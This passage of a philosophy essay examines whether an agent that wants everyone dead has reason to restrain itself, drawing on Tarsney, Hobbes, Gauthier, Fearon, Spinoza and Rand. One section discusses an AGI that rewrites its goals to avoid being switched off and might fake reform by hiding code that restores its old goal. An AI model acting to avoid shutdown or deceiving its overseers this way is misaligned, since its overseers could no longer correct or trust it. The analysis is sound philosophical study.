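Tarsney is more sympathetic than Gallow or Thorstad to the idea of convergent goals. He defines an agent's power, roughly, as the range of outcomes it can bring about and how reliably it can do so. He treats survival as one form of power, since a living agent can normally do more than a dead one. An agent with random ends is more likely than not to choose an option that gives it everything another option does and more. If the extra power would let the agent improve its prospects whatever it wanted, almost any agent would choose it and even take some risk to get it.

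That risk can include a risk of death. Suppose the destroyer has an illness that will kill it within a year, which leaves it a 0.1 chance of finishing its project. A dangerous operation would cure it and raise the chance to 0.5, but if the operation kills it, the chance is zero. If p is the risk of dying in the operation, it should have the operation when

(1 − p) × 0.5 > 0.1,

which means whenever p is below 0.8. An agent that was simply trying to avoid death for as long as possible might refuse an operation that was 70% likely to kill it. The destroyer would accept, because a small chance of a long life is worth more to its project than a certain few months.

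Tarsney's results have an important limit because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Suppose an agent will get one of ten outcomes. It can remove the outcome it likes least and get one of the other nine at random, or it can keep all ten and make its favourite three times as likely as each of the others (a 3/12 chance, compared with 1/12 for each other outcome).

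| | Strike out the worst | Favour the best |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine outcomes equally and hates one | 1 | 0.92 |
| Likes one outcome and cares about no other | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The numbers are expected utilities, with 1 for an outcome the agent likes and 0 for one it doesn't. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from disaster, so it should rule out the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please should favour the best. An agent that cares only about total destruction is very hard to please, so it will risk its own survival for a small chance of killing everyone, where an agent content with most outcomes would avoid that risk.

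The convergence argument is most useful for predicting behaviour when one option is better for almost any end. Tarsney thinks this is likeliest when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Nearly every agent would want such power, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less useful in a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for such power and seeking it is dangerous. A destroyer that will soon be able to kill everyone has a very strong reason to stay alive until then, but one surrounded by equals may do better to attack now, even if it dies as a result.

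### How strong the reason to survive is

The claim that any goal-directed agent must preserve itself is too strong. Many agents have a reason to survive, because many goals take time and need a particular agent to work on them. But that reason comes entirely from the goal, and it is only as strong as the difference survival makes to achieving it. Survival makes a large difference for the destroyer with the 300-year weapon and a slight one for the destroyer with the reliable machine. For the destroyer with the bomb, survival works against the goal.

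A person who values her own life has a reason to go on living even when her projects fail. But if the destroyer learned that it could never kill anyone or otherwise change how many creatures lived, it would have no reason to step out of the way of a falling rock.

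## Whether the need to survive would restrain the destroyer

As long as the destroyer has victims left and nobody else will kill them, it has a reason to stay alive. This could protect the victims, because attacking people makes enemies who can kill the attacker. An agent that needs to survive may therefore do best to leave its neighbours alone. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, tried to derive most of morality from this kind of reasoning, without assuming that people start out caring about one another.

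### Hobbes on fear and peace

Hobbes begins with people who have no government. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but nobody is strong enough to be safe, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or by joining forces. If two people want something they can't share, they become enemies. Nobody can trust the rest to keep away, so the most reasonable way to be secure is "anticipation", Hobbes's term for overpowering as many people as possible, by force or cunning, until nobody left is a threat. Even people who would happily live on a small farm have to do this, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest, and those who only defend themselves will eventually lose.

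Fear of death, the wish for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one all give people a reason to get out of this condition. Hobbes thinks they can then work out the terms of peace by reasoning, and he calls these terms laws of nature. The first is to seek peace, the second is to give up whatever rights stand in its way, provided others do the same, and the third is to keep agreements. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he calls them "theorems" about how people can preserve themselves and says they aren't strictly laws. They are hypothetical imperatives in Kant's sense, so an instrumentalist can accept them all.

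The laws also don't require people to act on them until they have some assurance that others will, because someone who kept his promises where nobody else did would make himself easy prey. Hobbes's remedy is a sovereign who can punish anyone who breaks the peace.

Hobbes then answers a character called the Foole, who asks why he shouldn't break an agreement whenever it pays. The Foole is thinking of a prize, such as a kingdom, large enough that its winner need never fear anyone again. Hobbes replies that treachery is too risky to be in the Foole's interest. Nobody can defend himself alone, so everybody needs allies, and allies won't knowingly keep a man who thinks it reasonable to betray them. He may survive if they fail to notice what he is, but he can't reasonably count on their mistakes. A rebel who wins a throne has also been lucky, and he has shown others how to take it from him.

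This is good advice for a destroyer with ordinary human powers. It would need other people to grow its food and guard it while it slept, so it might have to behave well for years. A much more powerful destroyer could ignore the advice, because Hobbes's premises would not be true of it. If no trick or alliance could kill it, it would have no equals in Hobbes's sense. If it had machines to feed and defend it, it wouldn't need allies. And if it broke its agreements only once, by killing everyone, nobody would remain to shut it out or copy its methods. It would be in the position the Foole described, and Hobbes's only reply is that no human being could reasonably expect to reach that position.

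A more basic problem doesn't depend on how strong the destroyer is. Hobbes offers people a safe life in return for giving up war, and someone who enjoys being alive gains a lot from that. The destroyer values its life only for the killing it can do. If there are ten others and a perfect peace would keep them all alive, living under that peace is worth −10 to the destroyer, the same as dying. So it has no reason to accept a peace it could never break, though it could have a reason to accept one it expected to break later.

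Hobbes's argument works better on an agent that also wants to live for its own sake. Suppose such an agent values its own life as much as the deaths of six others, and there are again ten others. If it keeps the peace, it gets 6. If it attacks, it has a chance s of killing all ten and surviving, which is worth 16 to it, and otherwise it dies without killing anyone, which is worth 0. It should attack when

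16 × s > 6,

which means whenever s is above 0.375. Its love of life protects the others only while they are strong enough to keep its chances below that figure. Hobbes makes a similar point about armies. No fixed number of defenders is enough, he says, because it depends on the enemy. There are enough of them when the odds don't favour the enemy so plainly that he decides to try.

### When to attack

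The destroyer in the test case has no love of life to weigh against killing, so its need to survive affects only when it attacks. Let s be its chance of killing everyone if it attacks now. If it waits, it has a chance w of surviving long enough to attack later, and the later attack has a chance s′ of killing everyone. To keep things simple, suppose that it gets only one attempt, and that a failed attack kills nobody except the destroyer. It should attack now if

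s > w × s′.

Suppose its chance of success is 0.2 now and would be 0.6 once it had built a better weapon.

- If waiting is fairly safe, with w at 0.9, then waiting gives it a 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 chance of success. That is better than 0.2, so it should wait.
- If waiting is dangerous, with w at 0.3, then waiting gives it only a 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 chance. It should attack now.

The switch comes when w is one third.

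While it waits, the destroyer may pay its debts and keep its promises, like Piper's courteous schemer, but its neighbours are in more danger than if it had attacked at once. An attack today would have a 20% chance of killing them all, whereas a destroyer that waits has a 54% chance of killing them eventually. This kind of result follows from the model, because the destroyer waits only when waiting makes everyone's death more likely. The delay does give the neighbours time, which is worth having if they can use it to become harder to kill.

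The destroyer may not wait long. Its chance of succeeding later is w × s′, where w is its chance of surviving the wait and s′ is its chance of success if it survives. Since s′ can't exceed 100%, w × s′ can't exceed w. Once its chance of success today is greater than w, the destroyer should attack, however good its future weapons would be.

Threatening the destroyer can bring the attack forward. Suppose it is waiting, with w at 0.9, when it learns that its neighbours plan to hunt it down. If that cuts w to 0.3, it should attack at once. Slow defences can have the same effect. If the neighbours start digging shelters that will eventually cut s′ from 0.6 to 0.2, waiting gives the destroyer only a 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 chance, so it should attack before they finish. Shelters that were ready immediately would be much better because they would also lower s.

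A threat to retaliate works differently. Suppose now that the destroyer might survive a failed attack and try once more with the better weapon. If r is its chance of surviving to do so, then attacking now gives it a total chance of success of

s + (1 − s) × r × s′.

With r at 0.9, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.632, which is more than the 0.54 it would get by waiting. If its neighbours could ensure it never survived a failed attack, the figure would fall to 0.2, and it should wait.

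Threats of retaliation are often hard to believe. MacIntosh's (1992) *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* discusses a nuclear power that wants as little harm as possible. Firing back after an attack would only add to the harm, so an enemy may doubt that the power would do it. The destroyer's neighbours can make a believable threat, because killing it after a failed attack would prevent the next one. But if they know what it wants, they have nearly as good a reason to kill it *before* it attacks, and they will struggle to convince it that they won't. If they fail to convince it, it will think waiting is dangerous and may attack now.

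### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Hobbes thought people needed a sovereign because he didn't trust them to keep agreements when they could gain by breaking them. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational agents could keep such agreements without one. Suppose two farmers can each spend a day helping with the other's harvest, and each day of help saves the farmer who receives it three days of work. The table shows how many days the first farmer gains.

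| | The other helps | The other doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | 2 | −1 |
| She doesn't help | 3 | 0 |

Each farmer gains more by staying at home, whatever the other does. But if both stay at home, each gets 0, whereas each would have got 2 if both had helped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Gauthier calls someone who always does whatever best serves her own ends a straightforward maximiser. A *constrained* maximiser will keep an agreement even when breaking it would pay, on two conditions. First, she must be better off if everyone keeps the agreement than if everyone goes their own way, and her share of the gains must be roughly fair. She must also expect to come out ahead given the people she is actually dealing with. If the farmer thinks her neighbour will help with probability q, then helping is worth

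2 × q − 1 × (1 − q) = 3q − 1,

which is more than 0 when q is above one third. So she will help a neighbour who seems fairly trustworthy, but not one who seems likely to cheat.

Such a farmer gives up the payoff of 3 she could get by accepting help and then staying at home. Gauthier still thinks this is rational. If people can roughly tell her character, they will make agreements with her only if she is the sort of person who keeps them, so being a constrained maximiser serves her ends better than being a straightforward one. He argues that if it is rational to become that sort of person, it is rational to act like one.

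The last step is doubtful because, as MacIntosh (1991) points out in *Preference's Progress*, the farmer's disposition to help in return has served its purpose once the neighbour has helped. By Gauthier's own test, she should now drop it and stay at home. If she has made herself unable to drop it, she will help only because the disposition forces her to, not because helping is rational.

Parfit (2001) allows that someone who has profited from being trustworthy may think it rational to stay that way when it becomes a burden. He finds this much less plausible for threats. If a man once saved his life by becoming the kind of person who ignores threats, it is hard to see why he should ignore a threat when doing so will now kill him. Gauthier seems to have retreated on threats. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier's 1984 theory was meant to make it rational to carry out threats as well as promises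 to cooperate, while his 1994 theory covered only the promises.

Even if Gauthier is right about promises, his argument may not apply to the destroyer and its victims. Suppose there are ten victims and that fighting would kill five of them on average. The destroyer does better by fighting if an agreement would let fewer than five die, and the victims do better by fighting if more than five would die. If exactly five would die, neither side gains from agreeing. No agreement leaves both sides better off than conflict, so Gauthier's first condition can't hold.

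The destroyer could still be a constrained maximiser with other destroyers. Two of them might agree to kill everyone else before turning on each other, and each might expect more deaths that way than if they fought each other first. Gauthier's reasoning would then imply that each should keep the agreement.

### A bargain over how many die

The example of the ten victims assumes that fighting causes no losses apart from the deaths. In practice, both sides usually lose something else too, which can make a deal possible. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He imagines two parties dividing $100, either of whom can start a war. War costs each party $20, and each has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war.

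A similar deal is possible with the destroyer. Suppose a hundred creatures live on an island. If the destroyer fights them, it has a 50% chance of killing them all and a 50% chance of dying without killing anyone, so the expected number of deaths is 50. Fighting would also use up the fuel it needs to reach a second island, where it could kill ten undefended creatures. For the islanders, fighting would mean burnt crops and crippling injuries, which they consider as bad as ten more deaths.

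| | Fight | Agree on 45 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths the destroyer expects to cause | 50 | 45 + 10 = 55 |
| Loss to the islanders, counted in deaths | 50 + 10 = 60 | 45 |

Both sides prefer the agreement to fighting, as they would any agreement on more than 40 and fewer than 60 deaths. So there can be an outcome better for both sides than conflict, and Gauthier's argument might apply after all. But the bargain would settle only how many islanders die. It would also doom the ten creatures on the second island, who have no part in the negotiations.

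The islanders would have to decide which of them should die. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts they might otherwise have fought over. The islanders could also draw lots, and beforehand each might prefer a 45% chance of death to a fight that carries a 50% chance of death and leaves the survivors with a ruined island. After the draw, the forty-five losers would have every reason to fight.

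The deal also depends on what each side wants and believes. Fearon assumes that neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff. A destroyer that cared only about *total* destruction would prefer the gamble, since forty-five deaths would be worth nothing to it if anyone survived. Fearon also shows that disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal. If both parties in the $100 example are sure they would win, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split can satisfy both.

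They could try to settle the disagreement by revealing what they know, but that can lose them an advantage. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew better than Russia how the two armies compared. Fearon argues that Japan might have spoiled its chances of winning by explaining how it planned to win. A destroyer with a secret weapon has the same problem, because it can't prove how strong it is without helping its victims prepare.

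Suppose the two sides overcome all this and agree on forty-five deaths. The destroyer still wants the other fifty-five islanders dead, and there are now fewer of them to resist it. If this raises its chance of winning a fight from 50% to 80%, it can expect another 0.8 × 55 = 44 deaths by attacking. That would bring the total to 89, so islanders who foresee this should fight at the start, when the expected number of deaths is only 50. The destroyer may sincerely say that it prefers the agreement to a war, but it can't make a believable promise to stop at forty-five.

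Fearon calls this a commitment problem and describes something like it between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant to hand them over, largely because they expected him to use the stronger position the islands would give him to demand more. The two countries fought a costly war that both had clearly wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind all the commitment problems Fearon discusses, and handing over forty-five of a hundred defenders would be a very large shift.

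Repeated dealings often keep people honest, because someone who cheats a partner loses that partner's future cooperation. This doesn't work if the cheating kills the partner. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, although both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, however long they expect to be neighbours. The destroyer is harder to deal with than either gunslinger, because it prefers a gunfight it might win to a lasting peace.

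Fearon notes that a growing power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away the source of its new strength. Perhaps the destroyer could surrender its weapon as part of the bargain. But the islanders would have no reason to let forty-five of their number die once the weapon was surrendered, and the destroyer would have no reason to surrender it once the forty-five were dead. A sheriff could enforce the bargain, but a sheriff strong enough to limit the destroyer to forty-five deaths could presumably have prevented all of them.

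### Changing what the destroyer wants

The victims would be much safer if the destroyer stopped wanting to kill them. Agents normally have good reason to keep their final ends, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that pressure from other agents can give them a reason to change. They imagine a machine that cares only about making paperclips and realises that its programmers are likely to switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would break that promise once it was safe, and they would probably guess this. So it rewrites its own goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if it were switched off. It then no longer wants to turn everybody into paperclips, even when it later becomes powerful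 enough to do so.

The destroyer has this kind of reason only if it depends on how other agents treat it, those agents can at least partly see what its final end is, and changing that end would serve its *present* end better than keeping it would. Suppose again that there are ten others and that the destroyer's utility is minus the number of survivors. Suppose also that some of the ten are much stronger than the destroyer and can see what its aims are.

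- If it keeps its aim, the strong agents kill it at once and all ten live. This is worth −10.
- If it comes to care about the strong agents and their friends but still wants everyone else dead, they leave it alone, and it kills two creatures that they don't care about. This is worth −8.
- If it comes to care about everyone, all ten live. This is worth −10.

The destroyer should choose the partial change. It has no reason to reform completely, because by its present standard a complete reform is no better than death. Threatening its life would therefore not give it a reason, but the strong agents could do so by threatening to bring ten more creatures into the world unless it reformed completely. Refusing would then be worth −20 and complying −10.

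A real change in the destroyer's preferences is the strongest case for restraint, because a destroyer that has really changed needs no watching. MacIntosh argues that such a change can be both rational and real, because why an agent acquires a preference is separate from what the preference is for. An agent can therefore adopt an aim for a reason and keep it after it stops being useful. He thinks a nuclear power that hates harm should come to want retaliation for its own sake, at least against attackers whom the prospect of it would have deterred. It acquires this preference to prevent an attack, but if the attack comes anyway, it will retaliate because that is what it now wants. In the same way, a destroyer that came to care about its neighbours in order to escape death would go on caring about them after the danger had passed.

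Some people will doubt that anyone can choose to want something for its own sake. MacIntosh replies that an agent can arrange things so that the new preference develops. For example, a man who can't make himself enjoy running might join a club and run with his friends until he enjoys it.

A serious problem is that the destroyer would do even better by only pretending to reform. If it convinced the strong agents, it would escape death and keep its aim. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might even change its goal sincerely, after hiding a program in itself that would later restore the old one. Other agents would know this and demand evidence that is hard to fake. The reformed agent would also look for the hidden program, because it would no longer want its old goal back. So a real change is rational only if the other agents are stronger than the destroyer and hard enough to fool.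 Miller and colleagues accept that an agent that quickly became the most powerful would probably keep its original goal.

The original goal is also likely to survive in some form. Miller and colleagues think that agents competing fiercely with their equals would give up nearly everything they originally cared about to be attractive allies. But an agent making such a change would probably add a rule allowing further changes only if they serve its *original* goal, so the weight it gives that goal would be unlikely to reach zero.

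Another story illustrates why the destroyer would want the rule. An agent that loves paperclips and one that loves thumbtacks form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. They agree because, by their new shared standard, the extra thumbtacks make up for the loss of every paperclip. The first agent now hates the paperclips it once loved, although each change was rational when it was made. A destroyer without the rule might become a protector of life by similar steps, so a careful one would foresee this and include the rule.

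This kind of pressure also does not favour good ends over bad ones. In MacIntosh's example, someone who hates harm comes to want, in some circumstances, to cause a great deal of it. If the strongest agents in the world were destroyers that spared only those who shared their aim, a kind person might have the same sort of reason to come to love killing.

### Restraint and condemnation

A destroyer that attacks when it should have waited is irrational. With the numbers above, it gives up a 54% chance of killing everyone for a 20% chance. But its fault is impatience, the same fault as a rescuer who sets out too early and drowns.

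MacIntosh's view allows a criticism of *having* the destructive aim, which comes closer to criticizing the aim itself. He holds that a set of preferences is rational to have only if no other set would serve those same preferences better. If strong and watchful protectors surround the destroyer, its aim may fail this test, and an instrumentalist could call it irrational to go on wanting everyone dead. But the criticism no longer applies once the protectors leave or the destroyer learns to deceive them, and it would apply equally to a kind person surrounded by powerful destroyers.

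A desire-based theorist can say that the destroyer has a reason to spare its victims today, namely that doing so will help it to kill them later. But it would be odd to count this as a reason against killing.

Hobbes has a moral standard that the destroyer might fail. He says that a man who avoids unjust acts only out of fear remains unrighteous, because apparent benefit shapes his will and justice doesn't. So a destroyer that behaved perfectly for fifty years while it built its weapon would still be unrighteous. But Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a valid agreement. If the destroyer had never made one, killing everybody would do nobody an injustice in his sense. It might not even count as cruel, because Hobbes uses that word for taking revenge with no thought of any future good, and the destroyer kills to bring about a future it wants.

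Hobbes's argument bears most on what everyone else should do. Anyone who wants to live has reason to keep the destroyer too weak to think an attack worthwhile. If they decide to kill it first, they also have reason to keep their plans secret, since it may attack as soon as it finds out.

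## Deriving an ethics from the value of survival

So far the destroyer's own life has mattered to it only as a means to killing. Some writers argue that we can use survival as a standard for judging what agents want, because every living thing strives to survive. Others argue the same for the few means that nearly every agent needs. If either argument works, a critic could fault the destroyer's aim itself, starting from facts that an instrumentalist already accepts.

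### Spinoza on striving and agreement

Baruch Spinoza wrote his *Ethics* (1677) as numbered propositions with proofs, like a geometry textbook. In Part III he argues that nothing can destroy itself (proposition 4). He reasons that a thing's definition states what makes it what it is and contains nothing that could destroy it, so whatever destroys it must come from outside. He infers that each thing strives, as far as its own power allows, to go on existing (proposition 6).

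That inference has a gap, because a thing might contain nothing that would destroy it and still do nothing to keep itself going. A pebble doesn't break itself, but it doesn't seem to try to stay whole either. Spinoza uses "strives" broadly enough to cover the pebble's hardness, but striving of that kind needn't involve wanting anything, so it's a weak basis for an ethics.

Suicide looks like a counterexample. In a note to proposition 20 of Part IV, Spinoza answers that nobody kills himself from the necessity of his own nature. Someone may twist a man's sword hand and force the blade toward his own heart. A tyrant may order him to open his veins, as happened to Seneca, and he may obey to avoid something worse. Hidden outside causes may also alter his body and imagination until he takes on a different nature. This last explanation looks like a catch-all. A destroyer may carry a bomb to its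 victims because it has worked out that this is the best way to kill them, and a mother may drown because she has worked out that she can't get her children onto the raft any other way. Spinoza has to hold that something external has overpowered them both, but it is hard to see what that would be.

Even so, suppose he is right that everything strives to persist. Proposition 20 equates virtue with success in this striving: the more someone seeks his own advantage and manages to preserve himself, the more virtue he has. This sounds like pure selfishness, but Spinoza thinks it leads to concern for others:

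1. Things are good for us insofar as they agree with our nature.
2. Passions set people against one another, but people who live by reason always agree in nature (proposition 35).
3. So nothing is more useful to a person than other people who live by reason.
4. The greatest good of such people is one that all of them can enjoy equally (proposition 36). Spinoza thinks it is knowledge of God, by which he means nature as a whole.
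5. So people who live by reason want for others the good they want for themselves (proposition 37).

Hobbes's people keep the peace because they fear each other. Spinoza's reasonable people have a better motive, because they most want understanding, and one person can gain it without leaving less for anyone else. If you understand a proof, I can understand it too, and I may understand it sooner if you help me.

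The fourth step does not apply to the destroyer. Its greatest good is the death of everyone else, which not everyone can enjoy equally. If it wanted for others what it wants for itself, it would want each of them to kill everybody else, including the destroyer. Reasonable people are also not especially useful to it, because although they might teach it physics, they would be better at defending themselves.

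Spinoza would deny that the destroyer lives by reason. He holds that the goal of reason is understanding (proposition 26), whereas the destroyer wants understanding only as a means of killing. He also counts hatred as a passion, a kind of sadness that we blame on something outside us, but the destroyer in the test case needn't be sad or hate anyone. Instrumentalists also can't use the argument about understanding against the destroyer, because they reject the claim that reason has an end of its own.

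The argument also doesn't protect animals. In a note to proposition 37, Spinoza accepts that animals have feelings but says we may use them as we please, because their nature doesn't agree with ours. He says the objection to slaughtering them rests on superstition and soft-hearted pity. A human destroyer who accepted this argument would only have to spare people, and a nonhuman destroyer could use people as it pleased because their nature doesn't agree with its own.

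### Rand's argument and the indestructible robot

The novelist Ayn Rand (1905–1982), who called her philosophy Objectivism, thought that earlier moralists had started in the wrong place. They asked which values people should hold before asking why anyone needs values at all. Her own answer is in *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961), an essay that the Ayn Rand Institute publishes, and it goes roughly like this:

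1. A value is something that an agent acts to gain or keep.
2. So values exist only where an agent acts towards a goal and faces an alternative.
3. The one fundamental alternative is existence or non-existence, and only living things face it. Matter changes its form but never ceases to exist, whereas an organism that stops doing what its life requires will die.
4. So only living things can have values.
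5. An organism's other goals all serve its life, and its life serves no further goal.
6. So its own life is its ultimate value. Whatever furthers that life is good for it, and whatever threatens that life is bad.

Rand supports the fourth step by imagining an immortal, indestructible robot that moves and acts, but that nothing can damage or change. She thinks nothing could be for or against such a robot, so it could have no interests or goals.

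Robert Nozick replied in *On the Randian Argument* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), he objected that Rand had assumed what she needed to prove, that something non-living can't be harmed. Real robots break, sometimes through their own malfunctions. *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), which sides with Rand, reports that Nozick also asked whether someone could program a machine to value outcomes that make no difference to it, in which case it would have values despite having nothing to lose.

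Some Objectivists answer that we couldn't tell such a machine's goals from its side effects. Suppose an indestructible robot gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it walks. Why should the piles be its goal and not the footprints? A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but we can tell that pumping is its function, partly because it keeps the animal alive. Neither the piles nor the footprints affect whether the robot survives.

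We could also test what the robot is trying to do by kicking over a pile and waiting for rain to wash out the footprints. If the robot goes around a fence to fetch the stones and rebuilds the pile, but ignores the missing footprints, it seems fair to conclude that the piles are its goal. An indestructible destroyer would likewise show its goal by trying a second weapon when the first one failed. Objectivists could still insist that this isn't *valuing*, because the robot has nothing at stake. But then an indestructible destroyer would have no values, mistaken or otherwise, and Rand's ethics couldn't condemn it.

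Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, separates two features of the example: being destructible and having feelings. He first imagines a robot that can be destroyed and can act to prevent this, but feels nothing. He thinks it has no reason to do one thing rather than another, because it is only moving stuff around. He then imagines an indestructible robot with a full range of human emotions, which will be very sad if its house burns down. This robot plainly has a reason not to burn the house down. The possibility of death is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for having values, and Moen suggests that the capacity for happiness and suffering is what matters.

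He adds a human case in which survival is not at stake. You are about to have an operation and can buy an anaesthetic for $5. Without it you will be in agony, but you will recover just as well, because the nurses will strap you down and the surgeon will wear earplugs. You obviously have a reason to buy the anaesthetic, even though it does nothing to keep you alive.

According to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, medicine may one day remove any fixed upper limit on the human lifespan, and common readings of Rand's robot argument imply that life would then stop being our ultimate value. Rand's defenders could fairly reply that people who can still die in accidents still face her fundamental alternative. Even so, it would be odd if each improvement in safety brought us a little closer to having nothing to value.

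### Whether life must be the ultimate value

Even if only living things can value anything, it doesn't follow that life is what they should value most. People also need oxygen to value anything, but that doesn't make breathing their ultimate goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Mack similarly argued in 1984 that someone could accept Rand's link between value and life and still regard survival as a means to a life devoted to God, the common good or the environment.

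The fifth step was supposed to rule this out, but it has its own problems. Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, breaks Rand's reasoning into thirteen steps and finds eight fatal flaws. One is that organisms don't aim at survival in any sense that supports her argument. If she means only that their activity *results* in survival, it also results in body heat. If she means what natural selection has shaped them to do, that is to copy their genes, and many animals risk death to protect their young. If she means what creatures consciously aim at, people aim at many different things, and Rand herself often accused her opponents of aiming at self-destruction.

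Huemer also argues that the meaning of "value" changes during the argument. "Equality is one of John's values" may mean only that John thinks equality is good, whereas "equality is an important value" means that it *is* good. The first step of the argument uses "value" in something like the first sense, since people can act to gain things that are bad for them, but the last step requires the second sense.

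Rand doesn't think morality can require anyone to go on living. Her moral rules are hypothetical imperatives that apply to people if they choose to live. Suicide bombers are therefore a problem for her view. Moen quotes Darryl Wright, a sympathetic commentator, who finds it hard to describe "patently life-hating" terrorists as having chosen to live, and just as hard to accept that their nihilism excuses them from morality.

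Several of Rand's defenders have tried to show that choosing to live isn't optional. Douglas Rasmussen denies that morality depends on the choice. In his view, life is valuable because it is a process that exists for its own sake. Moen replies that this is a claim about biology. Our bodies may work to keep us alive, he says, but the right thing to do isn't always what they prompt us to do.

Nathaniel Branden, once Rand's closest associate, thought that an agent who acts against life contradicts himself. He reasoned that you must be alive to act, so by valuing anything you implicitly value the life that makes valuing possible. Moen grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that it shows only that an agent must value life to some extent, not that life must come first. A hedonist can love being alive while thinking that the point of it is pleasure. The destroyer is an even clearer case,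 since it values its life as a means to its destructive goal.

Irfan Khawaja compares the choice to live with the principle that nothing can be both so and not so at the same time. Nobody can prove that principle, but anyone who argues against it has to rely on it. The analogy works only if someone who pursues a different ultimate value has to rely on life being the ultimate value. Moen thinks that Khawaja, like Branden, confuses valuing life as the ultimate value with valuing it at all.

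Allan Gotthelf concedes that nothing makes the choice to live necessary but denies that it is therefore optional. He argues that choosing between vanilla and chocolate is optional because some further standard rates them about equally, whereas no standard exists prior to the choice to live. Moen answers that we have an option in the ordinary sense whenever we can choose one thing or another. Kantians and utilitarians, for example, have chosen other ultimate values and still seem to stay alive.

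Objectivists also have a more practical reply: any other ultimate end, followed consistently, would kill you. They argue that an hour spent on something that doesn't support your life uses up energy that could have supported it, and that this is bad for you even if the harm takes years to show, as with an unhealthy habit. There is some truth in this. But a woman who gives her weekends to chess and dies at 79 instead of 80 has made a mistake only if her aim was to live as long as possible, and Objectivists were supposed to be showing that this should be her aim. Nor does every other end lead to an early death. The destroyer with the 300-year weapon, for example, has to look after itself better than most people do.

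Moen's own solution is to replace life with happiness as the ultimate value. He argues that it is rational to choose to live if and only if you have reason to expect more happiness than unhappiness. This explains why a condemned man should prefer a lethal injection that kills him in ten minutes to a crucifixion that takes two days, although he would live longer on the cross. Moen also thinks that happiness is harder to opt out of than life. People can choose whether to make life their goal, but Moen finds, without choosing it, that happiness is better for him than suffering. Values therefore apply even to a terrorist who hates life, if he finds the same thing.

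It isn't clear that this helps against the destroyer. If it feels nothing, Moen has to place it "beyond good and evil", as he admits. If it feels happiness, it may feel most of it when it kills. Moen follows Rand in thinking that people's emotions depend on what they value. Obama's supporters, for example, were happy when he won the 2012 election, and Romney's weren't. Moen could therefore reply that the destroyer might adopt gentler values and be just as happy, with fewer enemies. This might well persuade someone who wanted happiness above all. But the destroyer wants to be happy only insofar as that helps it to kill, so it could accept all of Moen's psychology and still have no reason to change.

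### From one's own life to the lives of others

Rand's ultimate value is each agent's *own* life, so even if her argument worked, it wouldn't give anyone a reason to spare other people. Huemer thinks she assumes that everyone should do only what is good for himself. An altruist could agree that life is the only thing valuable for its own sake and set out to serve everyone's life. To rule this out, Rand needs to assume egoism, which her argument was supposed to prove.

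Rand also holds that each person is an end in himself, whom nobody may sacrifice to anyone else. Huemer asks in what sense Smith's life is an end in itself. If it is an end only *for Smith*, then Rand has not yet given Jones a reason not to sacrifice Smith, whose life can matter to Jones only as a means. If it is an end in an absolute sense, Rand has abandoned her view that things are good only for particular agents, and it becomes hard to see why Jones shouldn't promote Smith's life for its own sake.

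Rand responds by denying that rational people's interests conflict. In a passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reproduces, she says that there is no such conflict among people who don't desire "the unearned". This might hold for honest traders, but the destroyer wants something that conflicts with everyone's interests, and the argument from survival doesn't show that it can't want this. If "rational" already means "having no wish to take what belongs to others", then Rand's claim is true, but its moral content comes from that definition.

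She also argues that people who live by force depend on the people they rob, since if everyone looted, there would soon be nothing to loot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Rand lists the usual objection, that a few predators can do very well among many producers. Stalin and Mao, for example, kept themselves alive and in power by terror, myth and bribery. The destroyer needs producers only until it has machines to replace them, and the same is true of Hobbes's allies.

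Rand also often wrote that the standard is man's survival "qua man", meaning the life proper to a rational being, which a looter doesn't live even if he survives to ninety. Huemer and Moen both think she is equivocating. People must live in accordance with their nature in the sense that a man who tried to live like a snail would die, but the argument from life and death supports only this weak claim. It doesn't show that some of the ways a human being can survive are proper and others aren't. Huemer considers three tests of what is proper to a rational being. If the test is literal survival, it doesn't exclude the successful looter. If the test is life qua man, it is circular, because that is the idea that needs explaining. Any other test would mean that life wasn't the ultimate standard.

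Without the "qua man" clause, an ethics of survival may recommend killing. Huemer asks us to imagine that someone could gain a net benefit worth ten cents by torturing and killing five hundred people. Egoism implies that this person should do it. An egoist can deny that such a case ever arises, since murderers tend to suffer for their crimes, or accept the conclusion. On either answer, the victims' lives don't matter in themselves, and the same would be true if the benefit were an extra minute of life.

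Rand's theory does condemn a destructive agent that has chosen life as its ultimate value and then throws its life away on a bombing, because the agent has failed by its own standard. An instrumentalist could already make this criticism without Rand's argument about the robot.

### Turning useful means into final ends

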